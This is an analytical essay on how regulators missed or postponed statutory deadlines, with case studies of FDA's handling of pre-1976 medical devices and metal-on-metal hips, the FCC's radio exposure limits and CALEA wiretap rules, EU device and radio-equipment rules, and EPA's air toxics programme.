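The European Union had a similar delay without a comparable burden of proof. A 2012 EU regulation on biocidal products, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, generally bars active substances that disrupt the hormone system. Legislators gave the European Commission until December 13, 2013 to write the scientific criteria for identifying these "endocrine disruptors". The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued. The Commission argued that it first had to assess the impact of the criteria, but in *Sweden v Commission* (2015) the EU's General Court held that this didn't excuse missing a clear deadline and that the failure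 to act was unlawful. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017, and they took effect in June 2018, four and a half years after the deadline.

However, EU legislators had written an interim test into the regulation. Until the criteria arrived, authorities had to treat a substance as an endocrine disruptor if it fell into the existing hazard classes for both suspected carcinogens and substances suspected of harming reproduction. The test was crude, because it could miss some endocrine disruptors and include substances that don't disrupt hormones. But it let authorities refuse some suspect substances during the delay, whereas under TSCA an existing chemical stays on sale until EPA finishes its rule.

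## Medical devices: a temporary exception that lasted decades

Like TSCA's treatment of old chemicals, the American exception for old medical devices let products already in use stay on sale until an agency acted. But it also covered new models of the old types, so in 2008 a company could bring out a new artificial hip under an exception Congress had written for hips sold before May 28, 1976.

### Two routes to market

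US law sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need only general controls such as good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as powered bone drills, may also need controls written for that type of device. A device belongs in Class III if it sustains life, matters greatly for health or could pose an unreasonable risk, and too little is known to say that the controls for Classes I and II would be enough.

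Premarket approval, the normal requirement for class III devices, typically involves clinical data and a factory inspection. Class I and II devices that need review usually go through the lighter one, called 510(k) after a section of the law. The maker picks an existing device, the "predicate", and claims that the new device is equivalent to it. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also either have the same technology or come with data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions.

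Most 510(k) applications contain no clinical data, so they are much cheaper for both FDA and companies. GAO reports that in fiscal year 2005 FDA spent about $18,200 on an average 510(k) review and about $870,000 on an average premarket approval review. In 2009 FDA charged companies a standard fee of $3,693 for a 510(k) and $200,725 for a premarket approval application.

The predicate may have reached the market through a comparison with an earlier device. GAO points out that a company in 2008 could compare its product with the twentieth version of something sold before 1976. Small differences can add up over that many versions. Suppose each version fails 2% more often than the one before, a difference too small for a reviewer to notice. After twenty steps, the device would fail about 49% more often than the original.

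### Forty-three years to clear the list

FDA intended the 510(k) route to be temporary for the more than 170 old class III device types. But it had to classify each type before it could require premarket approval, and it didn't finish until 1987. The 1976 law then gave makers at least 30 months after classification, so FDA couldn't have required approval for the last types before 1990.

That year Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act, which set the 1995 deadline. Before deciding whether to keep a device type in class III, FDA had to collect safety data from makers. If it kept the type there, FDA then had a year to set a schedule for requiring approval. But the law didn't say when the schedule had to end, and makers could keep using the lighter route if FDA missed the dates.

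FDA's plan for carrying out the law ran past the deadline from the start. FDA's *Preamendments Class III Strategy* (1994) divided 117 types into groups and scheduled some of them for 1998. GAO checked what had happened to each group by October 2008:

| FDA's view of the device types in 1994 | Types | Moved to a lower class | Premarket approval required | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably high risk, high priority | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
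| Other types not considered for a lower class | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Strong candidates for a lower class | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Disused or rarely used | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| Total | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

With limited staff, FDA had decided on 98 of the 117 types. It had required approval for 53 types, but hardly anybody used 39 of those. Among the 73 types in ordinary use, it had required approval for only 14.

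The undecided types included high-risk devices. In fiscal years 2003 to 2007, FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III devices through the 510(k) route, across 24 types. FDA's database flagged two-thirds of these as implantable, life-sustaining or a significant risk, compared with a quarter of cleared class II devices. Thirty-nine of the clearances were for types that FDA had described in 1994 as an unreasonably high risk. FDA did look harder at class III submissions, and found 29% of them not equivalent to a predicate, compared with 3% for class II. But even a strict comparison with an untested predicate doesn't show that the new device is safe.

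In April 2009, three months after GAO's report, FDA ordered manufacturers to submit what they knew about the remaining device types. Later that year it started its 515 programme, named after another section of the law, to settle the 26 regulations still open. The clearances continued in the meantime, and Cardiovascular Business' *GAO says FDA needs stricter policies for some device approvals, recalls* put their number at about 67 between GAO's report and April 2011.

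FDA decided on seven device types in 2011 and 2012 under the old procedure. After the switch to administrative orders in July 2012, it decided on 17 more from 2013 to 2016, and on the last two in 2018 and 2019. The simpler procedure may have helped, but FDA had been collecting data since 2009 and would probably have sped up anyway. The new procedure also wasn't especially quick. The order on metal-on-metal hips took three years from proposal to final text, although there were only nine commenters and six of them broadly agreed with the proposal.

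All 26 regulations now have a final decision. However, the list left out old devices that FDA had never classified, such as the spinal sphere, an implant for fusing vertebrae. FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval Applications for Spinal Spheres* (2021) proposed requiring premarket approval for it, 45 years after the law passed.

### Why it took so long

Cost is the most obvious explanation. In the five years GAO studied, FDA reviewed 217 original applications for premarket approval and 342 class III submissions under 510(k). If only half of those 342 had been applications for premarket approval instead, FDA would have had almost 80% more of those applications to review, at an extra cost of nearly $150 million at 2005 rates. Congress had some warning of the expense. Before the 1976 law passed, FDA's parent department told Congress that the agency needed another $17 million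 to regulate devices, according to a history from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2019).

But cost doesn't explain why FDA left the most worrying types until last. It expected just seven applications for metal-on-metal hips, which would have cost about $6 million to review at the same rates.

Makers had good reason to welcome the delay, and petitions to move a device to a lower class could prolong it, but there is little evidence of regulatory capture. FDA rejected a petition on metal-on-metal hips in 2002, and nothing in the public record shows that firms caused the longer wait. When FDA finally worked through the list, it chose the stricter option more often. *FDA Calling For More PMAs Than 510(k)s*, a count by the trade publication The Gray Sheet, found that by August 2013 FDA had proposed or required approval for 14 devices and a lower class for 10. The interim default probably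 mattered more than lobbying, because it saved both FDA and the makers money for as long as FDA did nothing.

### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal hip, both the ball and the socket are metal, usually a cobalt-chromium alloy. Makers hoped these joints would dislocate less often and suit young, active patients. But as the surfaces rub together, they shed particles and ions that can damage the surrounding tissue. Some patients then need revision surgery to replace the implant.

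FDA had recognised for decades that it knew too little about these joints. In 1982 an expert panel advised that a performance standard would make them safe enough. FDA disagreed and put them in class III in 1987. In 1994 it listed them among the fifteen high-priority types and planned to propose requiring premarket approval that year, but it didn't publish a proposal until 2013.

In August 2001 FDA asked a second panel whether to move the hips to class II, and the panel voted five to two against. According to the 2013 proposal (*Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval*, Federal Register), panel members wanted longer follow-up of patients and better wear tests. They also worried that these joints shed much smaller particles than other hips, with unknown effects on the body. FDA agreed with the panel and turned down the petition, but it still didn't require premarket approval.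 It received another petition in 2005 and was still reviewing it in 2008. Between fiscal years 2003 and 2007, it cleared 20 more submissions for metal-on-metal hips.

The best-known failure was the ASR XL, a hip implant made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA's files to trace the implant's predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices. Many predicates in such chains have never been assessed for safety, and a device can usually still serve as a predicate after its maker has recalled it.

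FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's national registry of joint replacements reported that the implant needed revision unusually often. DePuy withdrew it there in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. That year, the registry for England and Wales reported that the implant's revision rate was about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

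Other metal-on-metal hips did less badly on average. The Australian registry's 2010 report found that 6.3% needed revision within seven years, compared with 3.7% to 4.2% for hips made of other materials. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012), surgeons had implanted metal-on-metal hips in more than 500,000 American patients. If the Australian rates applied to all of them, that would mean roughly 10,000 to 13,000 extra operations within seven years.

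That is only a rough guide to the harm the delay caused. Younger and more active patients may wear out any hip faster, so part of the difference may come from who received these joints. Some metal-on-metal models might also have passed if FDA had required approval, so some of the patients might still have received one.

Premarket approval might not have stopped the ASR XL. Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the problem was visible in the Australian registry after nine months, but the registry could be used to compare far more patients than most trials include. Suppose 5% of patients with a bad hip and 2% of those with a good one need revision within two years. In a trial with 150 patients in each group, the expected numbers of revisions would be about seven or eight and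 three, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 in each group, they would be 50 and 20, which would be hard to dismiss as chance. Redberg acknowledged in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that makers don't always run randomised trials even for premarket approval, and argued that FDA should require both the approval and the trials.

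FDA finally required premarket approval in February 2016. The law obliged it to consult an expert panel first, and FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) relied on the 2001 panel meeting for this. FDA added that it knew of no new information that would justify a different recommendation. Although the injuries and recalls had strengthened its case, FDA could have required approval in 2002 for much the same reasons, six years before it cleared the ASR XL.

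Makers had until May 18, 2016 to apply. FDA has not approved any metal-on-metal total hip since, and companies can't currently sell one legally in the United States, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant Systems*. But FDA has approved two metal-on-metal resurfacing systems, which cap the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it, after their makers supplied clinical data, so the requirement wasn't simply a ban.

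Premarket approval can also limit patients' ability to sue. In 1996 the Supreme Court let a patient sue under state law over a device that FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route. In 2008 it blocked similar claims over a device with premarket approval, because the state's requirements would have differed from the federal ones. Makers of 510(k) devices were therefore more exposed to lawsuits, which gave them some reason to be careful while FDA delayed. But patients usually sue after they are injured, which for an implant can be years after thousands of others have received the same model.

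### What FDA learned by waiting

For many other types, a strict rule in 1976 would have demanded more than FDA later thought necessary. By October 2008 FDA had decided on 55 of the 73 types in ordinary use and had moved 41 of those 55, about three-quarters, to a lower class. If each of the 41 types had three makers, and all had applied for premarket approval, FDA would have spent about $107 million at 2005 rates on reviews that it later considered unnecessary. Some makers would probably have stopped selling a useful device rather than pay for trials.

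New evidence doesn't explain all of those moves, because in 1990 Congress also changed the legal test for class II in a way that made it easier to put devices there. Better evidence of learning comes from the 42 device types that FDA said in 1994 were not candidates for a lower class. FDA made that list after the legal change, yet it had moved 18 of the 42 down by 2008. It had apparently changed its mind about a large share of the devices it considered riskiest, though the counts don't show whether it was persuaded by data or by pressure from manufacturers.

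FDA's decisions on the last 26 regulations were more evenly balanced. By my count from the status list, FDA kept ten device types wholly in class III, moved ten to a lower class, and split the other six between classes by use or technology. Electroconvulsive therapy devices, for example, are in class II for some uses and class III for others. Splitting a device type this way requires detailed evidence about each use, which legislators rarely have.

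However, FDA could have started with a strict rule and loosened it later, instead of leaving the lighter route open while it learned. It often reverses its decisions. FDA's *Reclassification* lists 33 moves to a lower class and 10 to a higher one between 2013 and 2025. For instance, FDA kept the female condom in class III in 2011 but moved the single-use version down in 2018. In 2016 it moved surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina up to class III.

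A strict rule would also have produced evidence sooner. In 2001, 25 years after the law passed, the hip panel still complained that it had too little clinical information. Makers had been selling these joints all that time without having to run a trial.

Congress could have limited the exception to models already on sale in 1976. Doctors could have kept using familiar devices, and the ASR XL would have needed premarket approval. But this limit would also have encouraged makers to keep selling old designs instead of improving them.

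### The standards that FDA didn't write

In 1976, Congress also expected FDA to write mandatory performance standards for class II devices, with technical requirements for each type of device. FDA appears to have issued only one under the device law. *Medical Devices; Establishment of a Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires* (1997) covered the wires and cables that connect patients to monitors and other equipment.

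Even that standard arrived seven years after Congress gave up on the original plan. The 1990 law let FDA rely instead on "special controls", a broad category that includes performance standards but also guidelines, patient registries and monitoring of devices already on sale. By then FDA had left the task almost untouched for 14 years, though the plan wasn't strictly abandoned, because Congress changed the law openly. Some regulations still have the old wording. eCFR's *Cardiovascular permanent or temporary pacemaker electrode*, part of the online code of federal regulations, lists the temporary electrode as "Class II (performance standards)".

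If FDA had followed the 1982 advice on metal-on-metal hips, the hips would have gone into class II pending a performance standard. Judging by the other missing standards, FDA would probably never have written one. Makers would have used the 510(k) route whether or not FDA followed the advice.

Special controls were easier to produce because FDA could often use a guidance document instead of a binding standard, but someone still had to write the guidance. The Gray Sheet's *Reclassification of preamendments devices* describes a rule in which FDA moved 28 device types to a lower class at once and held back ten others, six of them because it had no guidance to serve as special controls.

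### Europe postpones its own deadlines

The European Union's experience shows that legislators can also cause long delays when they write most of the requirements themselves. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 replaced directives from the 1990s and required stronger clinical evidence, especially for implants. Notified bodies, mostly private organisations appointed by national authorities, check riskier devices and issue certificates. The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, and manufacturers could generally keep using certificates issued under the old directives until May 2024 at the latest.

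EU legislators postponed the first date by a year because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023 they extended the transition again, because notified bodies couldn't assess all the old devices in time and hospitals risked losing products they needed. Makers of the riskiest devices now generally have until the end of 2027, and makers of most others until the end of 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly by removing the five-year limit on certificates.

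The EU's exception is much narrower than the American one was. To benefit from the 2023 extension, a manufacturer generally had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. It also can't significantly change the device's design or purpose. A company therefore can't use the extension to bring out a new hip implant, and it has to work towards meeting the new rules while it sells its existing one.

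## Telecoms: radio exposure limits, network interception and device security

In 1996 Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, 180 days to finish its limits on people's exposure to radio waves. The FCC met the deadline, whereas EPA and FDA took decades to reach many of their first decisions on old chemicals and devices. The FCC's original limits still apply thirty years later, but it has yet to give a court an adequate explanation of why they are still right.

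### Limits borrowed from experts

Unlike X-rays, radio waves lack the energy to strip electrons from atoms, but strong ones can heat body tissue enough to injure it. Scientists disagree about whether weaker ones have other, non-thermal effects, and whether any such effects are harmful. The FCC designed its exposure limits to protect only against heating.

President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on February 8, 1996, so the deadline fell on August 6, and the FCC adopted the limits on August 1. It could move quickly because it had already proposed a rule in 1993, and others had done most of the science. It based the limits on standards from the American National Standards Institute, the engineers' association IEEE and the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, according to *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission*, a 2021 ruling by the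 D.C. Circuit federal appeals court. The 1993 proposal had followed the engineers' standard. After EPA, FDA and other health agencies commented, the FCC took many of its final limits from the National Council instead, so it seems to have learned something between the draft and the final rule.

The limits are based on the exposure at which heating disrupts animals' behaviour, about 4 watts absorbed per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by 50 for safety gives the public's whole-body limit of 0.08 watts per kilogram. Phones must also stay below 1.6 watts per kilogram averaged over any one gram of tissue. The safety margin allows for errors about heating, but if a harmful non-thermal effect began at 0.02 watts per kilogram, the whole-body limit would allow four times that exposure.

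In the 1996 Act, Congress also barred states and cities from refusing an antenna tower because of its radio emissions if the tower meets the FCC's limits. State chemical bans helped bring about a stronger federal chemicals law in 2016, but the FCC faces no comparable pressure over towers.

### An inquiry that changed nothing

The FCC had copied numbers from expert bodies' standards into its own rules, so the rules stayed the same when those bodies revised their standards. By 2013 IEEE had published a major revision, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified radiofrequency radiation as possibly carcinogenic. GAO had recommended in 2012 that the FCC reassess its limit for phones. In March 2013 the FCC opened an inquiry into whether the limits suited children, whether it should require extra precautions or better consumer information, and whether it was testing phones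 properly.

Updating the limits wouldn't necessarily have made them stricter. For exposure of a small part of the body, IEEE's revision had loosened the limit to 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over ten grams of tissue instead of one. By not revising its limits, the FCC kept American phones under a tighter rule than IEEE now recommended, so the failure to update doesn't by itself show that the FCC was favouring the industry.

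In December 2019 the FCC closed the inquiry, finding "no appropriate basis" for proposing new limits. In the same order it rewrote much of the procedure firms use to show compliance. The FCC's *Human Exposure to Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields* (2020) lists new exemptions from evaluation, based on a transmitter's power, frequency and distance from people. The FCC evidently had the staff to revise its exposure rules, but it put much less work into explaining why the limits should stay.

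### What the court decided, and what it didn't

On August 13, 2021, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that the FCC had acted arbitrarily. The FCC had answered studies of possible harm mainly by citing a web page, a statement and a letter from the FDA. In them, the FDA said that the evidence as a whole gave no cause for concern, but it didn't explain how it had dealt with studies that suggested otherwise. The FCC also argued that no health agency had raised an alarm. The majority replied that an agency's silence doesn't show that it has looked at the evidence. The FCC had also ignored a letter from the Department of the Interior about possible harm to migratory birds, though it claimed to have considered other agencies' views.

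Congress had deferred the question to the FCC, which had in effect passed it on to the FDA, and neither agency had published its reasoning. Theodora Scarato, one of the people who sued, argues in a paper summarised in Environmental Health News' *U.S. cell tower & cell phone radiation policy fails public health* that the FCC lacks expertise in health and that the agencies it relies on haven't reviewed all the evidence. She is not neutral, but the court found much the same gap.

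The FCC could have met the legal standard quite easily. The judges accepted its position on cancer, where it had given reasons. A government study had found cancer in rodents exposed to phone radiation, and the FCC pointed out that the animals were exposed across their whole bodies, at higher levels and for longer than people are, and that the radiation came from older phone technology. It also cited a detailed critique by an international expert body. A similar discussion of memory and fertility might have saved much of the rest of the order.

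The court took "no position in the scientific debate" and said there might be good reasons to leave the limits alone, so its ruling is not evidence that they are unsafe. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, offered several such reasons. One review that the majority cited listed 31 studies of people that found no significant effect on behaviour and 20 that found one, which in at least four cases was an improvement. Another review reported that 93 of 100 studies had found oxidative effects in living things, but it discussed an international exposure limit that is higher than the FCC's, so some of those studies may have tested exposures that the FCC already forbids. The majority replied that such arguments would probably have been enough if the FCC had made them itself.

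The World Health Organization says research has not causally linked any adverse health effect to wireless technologies, according to Fox News (2026). Some scientists disagree, and in May they sent a letter to the FCC and congressional leaders that drew on a new paper about cancer and reproductive harm in animals (NTXE News, 2026). Pappas (2026) reports that low-quality studies have plagued the whole subject. Harm below the limits remains unproven, but poor studies can miss a real effect as easily as they can produce a false one, so there is a good case for a careful review.

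### Still waiting for a reply

The court left the limits in force and set no date for the FCC's new explanation. In April 2026, more than four and a half years after the ruling, the lead challenger was still asking the FCC to comply, as Dreid (2026) reported in *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks*.

Other parts of the government have become more active. In January 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees FDA, confirmed that it was studying electromagnetic radiation, and FDA took down web pages with its old conclusions about phones. An analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *RFK Jr. 'Very Concerned' About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study* (2026) doubted that new wireless rules would follow. On September 17, HHS (2026) asked experts and the public for evidence of health effects. HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was one of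 the lawyers on the challengers' brief in the 2021 case. If HHS reports harm, it will need to show its reasoning very openly, or critics will attribute the finding to Kennedy's earlier views.

Meanwhile, the FCC has been narrowing the environmental reviews in which it applies the limits. The court described the limits as the FCC's way of meeting its duties under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions. The FCC's draft order of September 9, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), would stop treating most wireless installations as major federal actions unless their antenna structures need registration. On September 30, the FCC voted to revise the rules, according to *FCC Eases Environmental Policy for Communications Towers* (Stine, 2026). PEER, an environmental advocacy group, argues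 that removing most installations from review also removes them from the exposure rules. If PEER is right, the FCC has reduced the reach of its 1996 limits without first explaining whether they are adequate.

Closing the inquiry in 2019 was an openly made decision not to regulate, so it wasn't abandonment. The lack of a reply since 2021 is closer to abandonment. The argument that the regulator was captured is weak, because nobody has shown that stricter limits would serve the public better.

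### A wiretap standard written by the industry

The FCC's rules on wiretapping have changed much more, largely because the FBI kept asking for changes. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), enacted on October 25, 1994, requires phone companies to build their networks so that police with legal authority can intercept calls and obtain "call-identifying information", such as the numbers dialled. Congress passed it after the FBI described 183 instances in which technology had hindered authorised surveillance.

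Congress left the engineering to the industry. Under CALEA, a carrier that meets an accepted industry standard counts as complying with the law, a safe harbour much like the EU's presumption of conformity. The basic duty applies even if no standard exists, and carriers that fail to comply risk fines of up to $10,000 a day, so they had good reason to produce one. Anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the FCC to write its own requirements, which must be cost-effective, protect the privacy of communications that police aren't entitled to intercept, and keep down costs for residential customers.

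The Telecommunications Industry Association, an accredited standards body, published J-STD-025 in December 1997 after two years of work and lengthy negotiations with the FBI, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000). In March 1998 the Justice Department and the FBI objected that the standard lacked nine capabilities they wanted, which became known as the "punch list". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected the same month that the standard already gave police too much. It opposed a requirement to reveal which antenna a mobile phone was using at the start and end of a call, and another on data sent in packets, both of which the industry had accepted. When firms and a government agency negotiate, they can settle their differences in ways that harm people who took no part, such as the phone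 users here.

In August 1999 the FCC's *Third Report and Order* kept the entire standard and added six of the nine punch-list items, two of them only in part. Industry and privacy groups challenged the other four additions, along with the antenna and packet requirements from the industry's standard. On August 15, 2000, the court upheld those two requirements but struck down the four additions.

The judges found that the FCC had never explained how a busy signal, for example, identifies where a call ends, which the statute's definition seemed to require. They also found that it had not justified the expense. It relied on an estimate that the original standard would bring software suppliers $916 million in revenue and the punch list another $414 million, an increase of about 45%, and called the additional costs "not so exorbitant". The judges found that the FCC had paid too little attention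 to privacy as well. Its own lawyer told them that it had addressed privacy "with a little bit of hand wringing and worrying". One item on the punch list would have given police every digit a person dialled after a call connected, including bank account numbers.

The court considered these failings especially serious because Congress had given the industry the "first crack" at the standard. The FCC could change the industry's text only after finding it deficient, so writing the first draft gave the industry a legal advantage as well as a practical one.

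That advantage didn't last. RCR Wireless reported that when the FCC reconsidered the four items, the government argued that most of the cost of upgrading the networks would arise with or without them, which the industry disputed. The FCC (2002) then found that CALEA authorised all four and required carriers to provide them. The lawsuit had delayed the additions and forced the FCC to explain them, but the FBI still got them. A reply to the 2021 ruling on radio exposure could likewise leave the limits unchanged.

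CALEA originally gave carriers four years to comply, until October 25, 1998. The industry published its standard only ten months before that deadline, and manufacturers still had to design and build the equipment, so the FCC postponed compliance with the basic standard to June 30, 2000. It first set a deadline of September 30, 2001 for the punch list, but after the court case it moved that to June 30, 2002, nearly eight years after Congress passed the law. A safe harbour gives firms less reason to write a standard if they can expect a postponement when the standard is late.

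The FCC later extended the rules to new technology. CALEA exempts "information services", and in 2000 the D.C. Circuit gave internet access as an example. In 2004 several law enforcement agencies asked the FCC to clarify how far the Act reached. The FCC decided in 2005 that it covered broadband providers and internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network, because they were replacing traditional phone service. The court upheld this decision in 2006. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) dealt with how those companies should comply, which they had to do by May 2007.

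### The security duty nobody settled

CALEA also requires carriers to keep their interception systems secure. Under section 105, a carrier must ensure that an interception on its premises can begin only if it is lawfully authorised and one of the carrier's employees takes part. The FCC wrote rules on this in 1999, mostly about internal policies and record-keeping. It didn't decide whether section 105 also required carriers to protect the rest of their networks against intruders.

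In late 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecoms companies. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied some information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. Congress had told carriers to safeguard such information thirty years earlier.

On January 16, 2025, four days before a change of administration, the FCC published a ruling that section 105 requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. It also proposed requiring carriers to certify each year that they have a plan for managing cybersecurity risks. Trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider. On November 20, 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposal. The majority said the earlier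 FCC had misread the statute and cited security improvements that carriers had voluntarily agreed to make.

The legal argument is reasonable, since section 105 refers to interceptions carried out within a carrier's "switching premises" and not to networks in general. But if the FCC's new reading is right, CALEA never imposed a general duty of network security, and only Congress can add one. The voluntary improvements may be real, but a carrier that drops them doesn't violate section 105. The trade associations had asked for the reversal, but a change of administration explains much of it, as with EPA's chemical procedures.

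### Europe's dormant security requirements

The European Union left a similar question open for even longer. Its Radio Equipment Directive of April 2014 covers products that send or receive radio signals, from phones to baby monitors. It included essential requirements to protect networks, personal data and privacy, and to guard against fraud. But these requirements applied to no product until the European Commission named the products in a delegated act, a type of secondary law that EU legislators empower the Commission to make. The legislators set no deadline for that act.

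By default, therefore, no requirement applied in the interim. In February 2017 the German telecoms regulator banned My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll that strangers could use to listen to children. The regulator relied on a German law against concealed surveillance devices because the Directive's privacy requirement did not yet apply.

The Commission adopted the delegated act in October 2021 and published it in January 2022. The act applied the network requirement to radio equipment that could connect to the internet, with some exceptions. The privacy requirement covered such equipment if it handled personal data, along with many toys, childcare products and wearable devices. The fraud requirement covered internet-connected equipment that people used to transfer money. Manufacturers had to comply from August 1, 2024.

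Manufacturers' incentives changed once that date was fixed. Until then, delay had spared them the requirements. Now, if no harmonised standard was ready in time, they would have to send their products to a notified body for assessment, which takes longer and usually costs more than checking compliance themselves. The Commission didn't formally request the standards from CEN and CENELEC until August 2022, and it gave them until September 30, 2023 to deliver. The standards bodies needed more time, so in July 2023 the Commission postponed the requirements by a year, to August 1, 2025.

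CEN and CENELEC published the three-part standard, EN 18031, in August 2024, the month the requirements were originally due to take effect. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on January 30, 2025, which left manufacturers six months to use it with legal effect before the requirements applied. Postponing the requirements by a year spared manufacturers a rush to the notified bodies, but it also meant that products sold during that year didn't have to meet them. The EU's AI Act later had the same problem with late standards.

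The Commission also limited the standard's legal effect. A product gets no presumption of conformity on the relevant points if its user can choose not to set a password. For some toys and childcare products, the presumption depends on parents being able to control access. For equipment that handles money, the Commission decided that the standard's tests for secure software updates weren't sufficient. A company that sells a home camera that works without a password can still apply EN 18031, but it can't rely on the standard alone to show that the camera is legal, and it generally has to go to a notified body.

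These restrictions show that the Commission checked the committee's work and found parts of it too weak, but not why those parts were weak. The industry may have pressed for optional passwords because they make products easier to sell and set up, or the committee may have wanted a standard that could fit very different devices. The drafts might show which, but outsiders can't easily see them, as is usual with standards committees.

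EU legislators settled the question of a common charger themselves, in the same Directive. In 2014 they had left the Commission to decide which devices must work with one, and manufacturers continued to use different chargers. In November 2022 the legislators wrote the USB-C port into the Directive, and the rule applied to new phones from December 28, 2024, seven months before the security requirements applied. This question was much easier because engineers had already agreed on the plug. But the legislators also let the Commission update the technical details, so a decision written into the statute need not be permanent.

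### Who can get an answer reopened

Congress asked the FCC for exposure limits within 180 days but didn't ask for a later review, so the FCC's obligation to Congress ended when it met that deadline in 1996. The limits would count as a success in a tally of met deadlines such as Atherley's. Environmental law didn't require a review either. In the 2021 case, the D.C. Circuit held that once an agency has assessed a regulation's environmental effects and adopted the regulation, it doesn't have to update the assessment, even if it is out of date.

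Courts rarely overturn an agency's refusal to reopen a rule. In 2004 the same court upheld the FCC's refusal to open an inquiry into non-thermal effects, partly because EPA and other agencies saw no compelling need for action. The FCC lost in 2021 after it asked for evidence, received a large amount and dismissed most of it. The judges' insistence on reasons is sensible, but it may discourage cautious agencies from opening inquiries, because opponents can later accuse them of ignoring the studies they collect.

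Congress let any person challenge the industry's interception standard, a right that was valuable mainly because the FBI had the staff and motivation to use it. If the radio exposure limits are too lax, nearly everyone might benefit from stricter ones, but no government agency has pressed for them as persistently as the FBI pressed its case on interception. The security duty in section 105 also had no such advocate until the 2024 intrusions, and the attention they drew led to a ruling that lasted ten months.

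A mandatory review would reduce dependence on outside pressure but wouldn't ensure a serious answer. The FCC spent more than six years reviewing the exposure limits and still said nothing about any specific health effect other than cancer.

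## Comparisons of laws before and after their terms were changed

From 1970 to 1990 EPA set standards for only seven toxic air pollutants. From 1990 to 2004 it issued 96 rules limiting toxic emissions from large industrial facilities, according to GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006). The first count is of pollutants and the second is of rules for whole industries, but that difference can't explain such a large increase. The agency and the subject stayed the same, but in 1990 Congress gave EPA a list of pollutants, a set of deadlines, and an easier question to answer.

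### Toxic air pollution before and after 1990

The Clean Air Act of 1970 told EPA to list hazardous pollutants and then limit each one strictly enough to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that EPA couldn't find a risk-free concentration for many carcinogens. Read literally, the law might have required zero emissions of those substances, which would have closed plants. EPA had to limit only the pollutants it had listed, so it had a good reason to keep the list short.

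The 1990 amendments put an initial list of 189 pollutants into the statute. They also based limits on what the cleanest plants already achieve instead of on how much pollution is safe. For existing facilities in a large industry, the limit must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12%. Suppose an industry has 50 plants, and the best six emit 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 9 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. Their average is 6, so every plant must emit 6 grams or less per tonne. EPA needs measurements from the plants to set this limit, but it doesn't need to resolve disputes about cancer risk.

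Congress deferred the health question again, to a review within eight years of each standard, in which EPA must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By then the technology rule is already cutting emissions, so a slow decision does less harm.

The law required standards for 40 categories of facility by November 1992, a quarter of all categories by 1994, half by 1997 and the rest by November 2000. EPA missed most of these dates. It published its own timetable a year late and assigned only six categories to the 1992 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2002 report *Air Toxics*. Of the 303 requirements that had come due across the programme, EPA had met 12 on time and 202 late, and 89 were outstanding, according to GAO figures reported in Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006). The new terms therefore produced many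 more rules, but hardly any were on time.

EPA was somewhat more punctual under the 1990 amendments as a whole. In 2005 GAO examined three main parts of the amendments and found that EPA had completed 256 of 338 duties with deadlines late, 94 of them by more than two years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, examined more than 1,000 deadlines in *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* and found a worse record. It reports that EPA missed 84% of them and that rules for whole industries were 7.8 years late on average.

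Several things changed at once in 1990, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Two comparisons within the same law help. Congress told EPA to study power plants and to regulate their toxic emissions only if this was "appropriate and necessary", and it set no date for a rule. EPA put coal- and oil-fired plants on its list in December 2000, tried to remove them in 2005 and lost in court in 2008. It published its first national limits on their toxic emissions in 2012, eight years after finishing the rules for other large facilities. But power companies are politically influential, which is probably why Congress treated them differently, and they might have delayed a rule with a deadline too.

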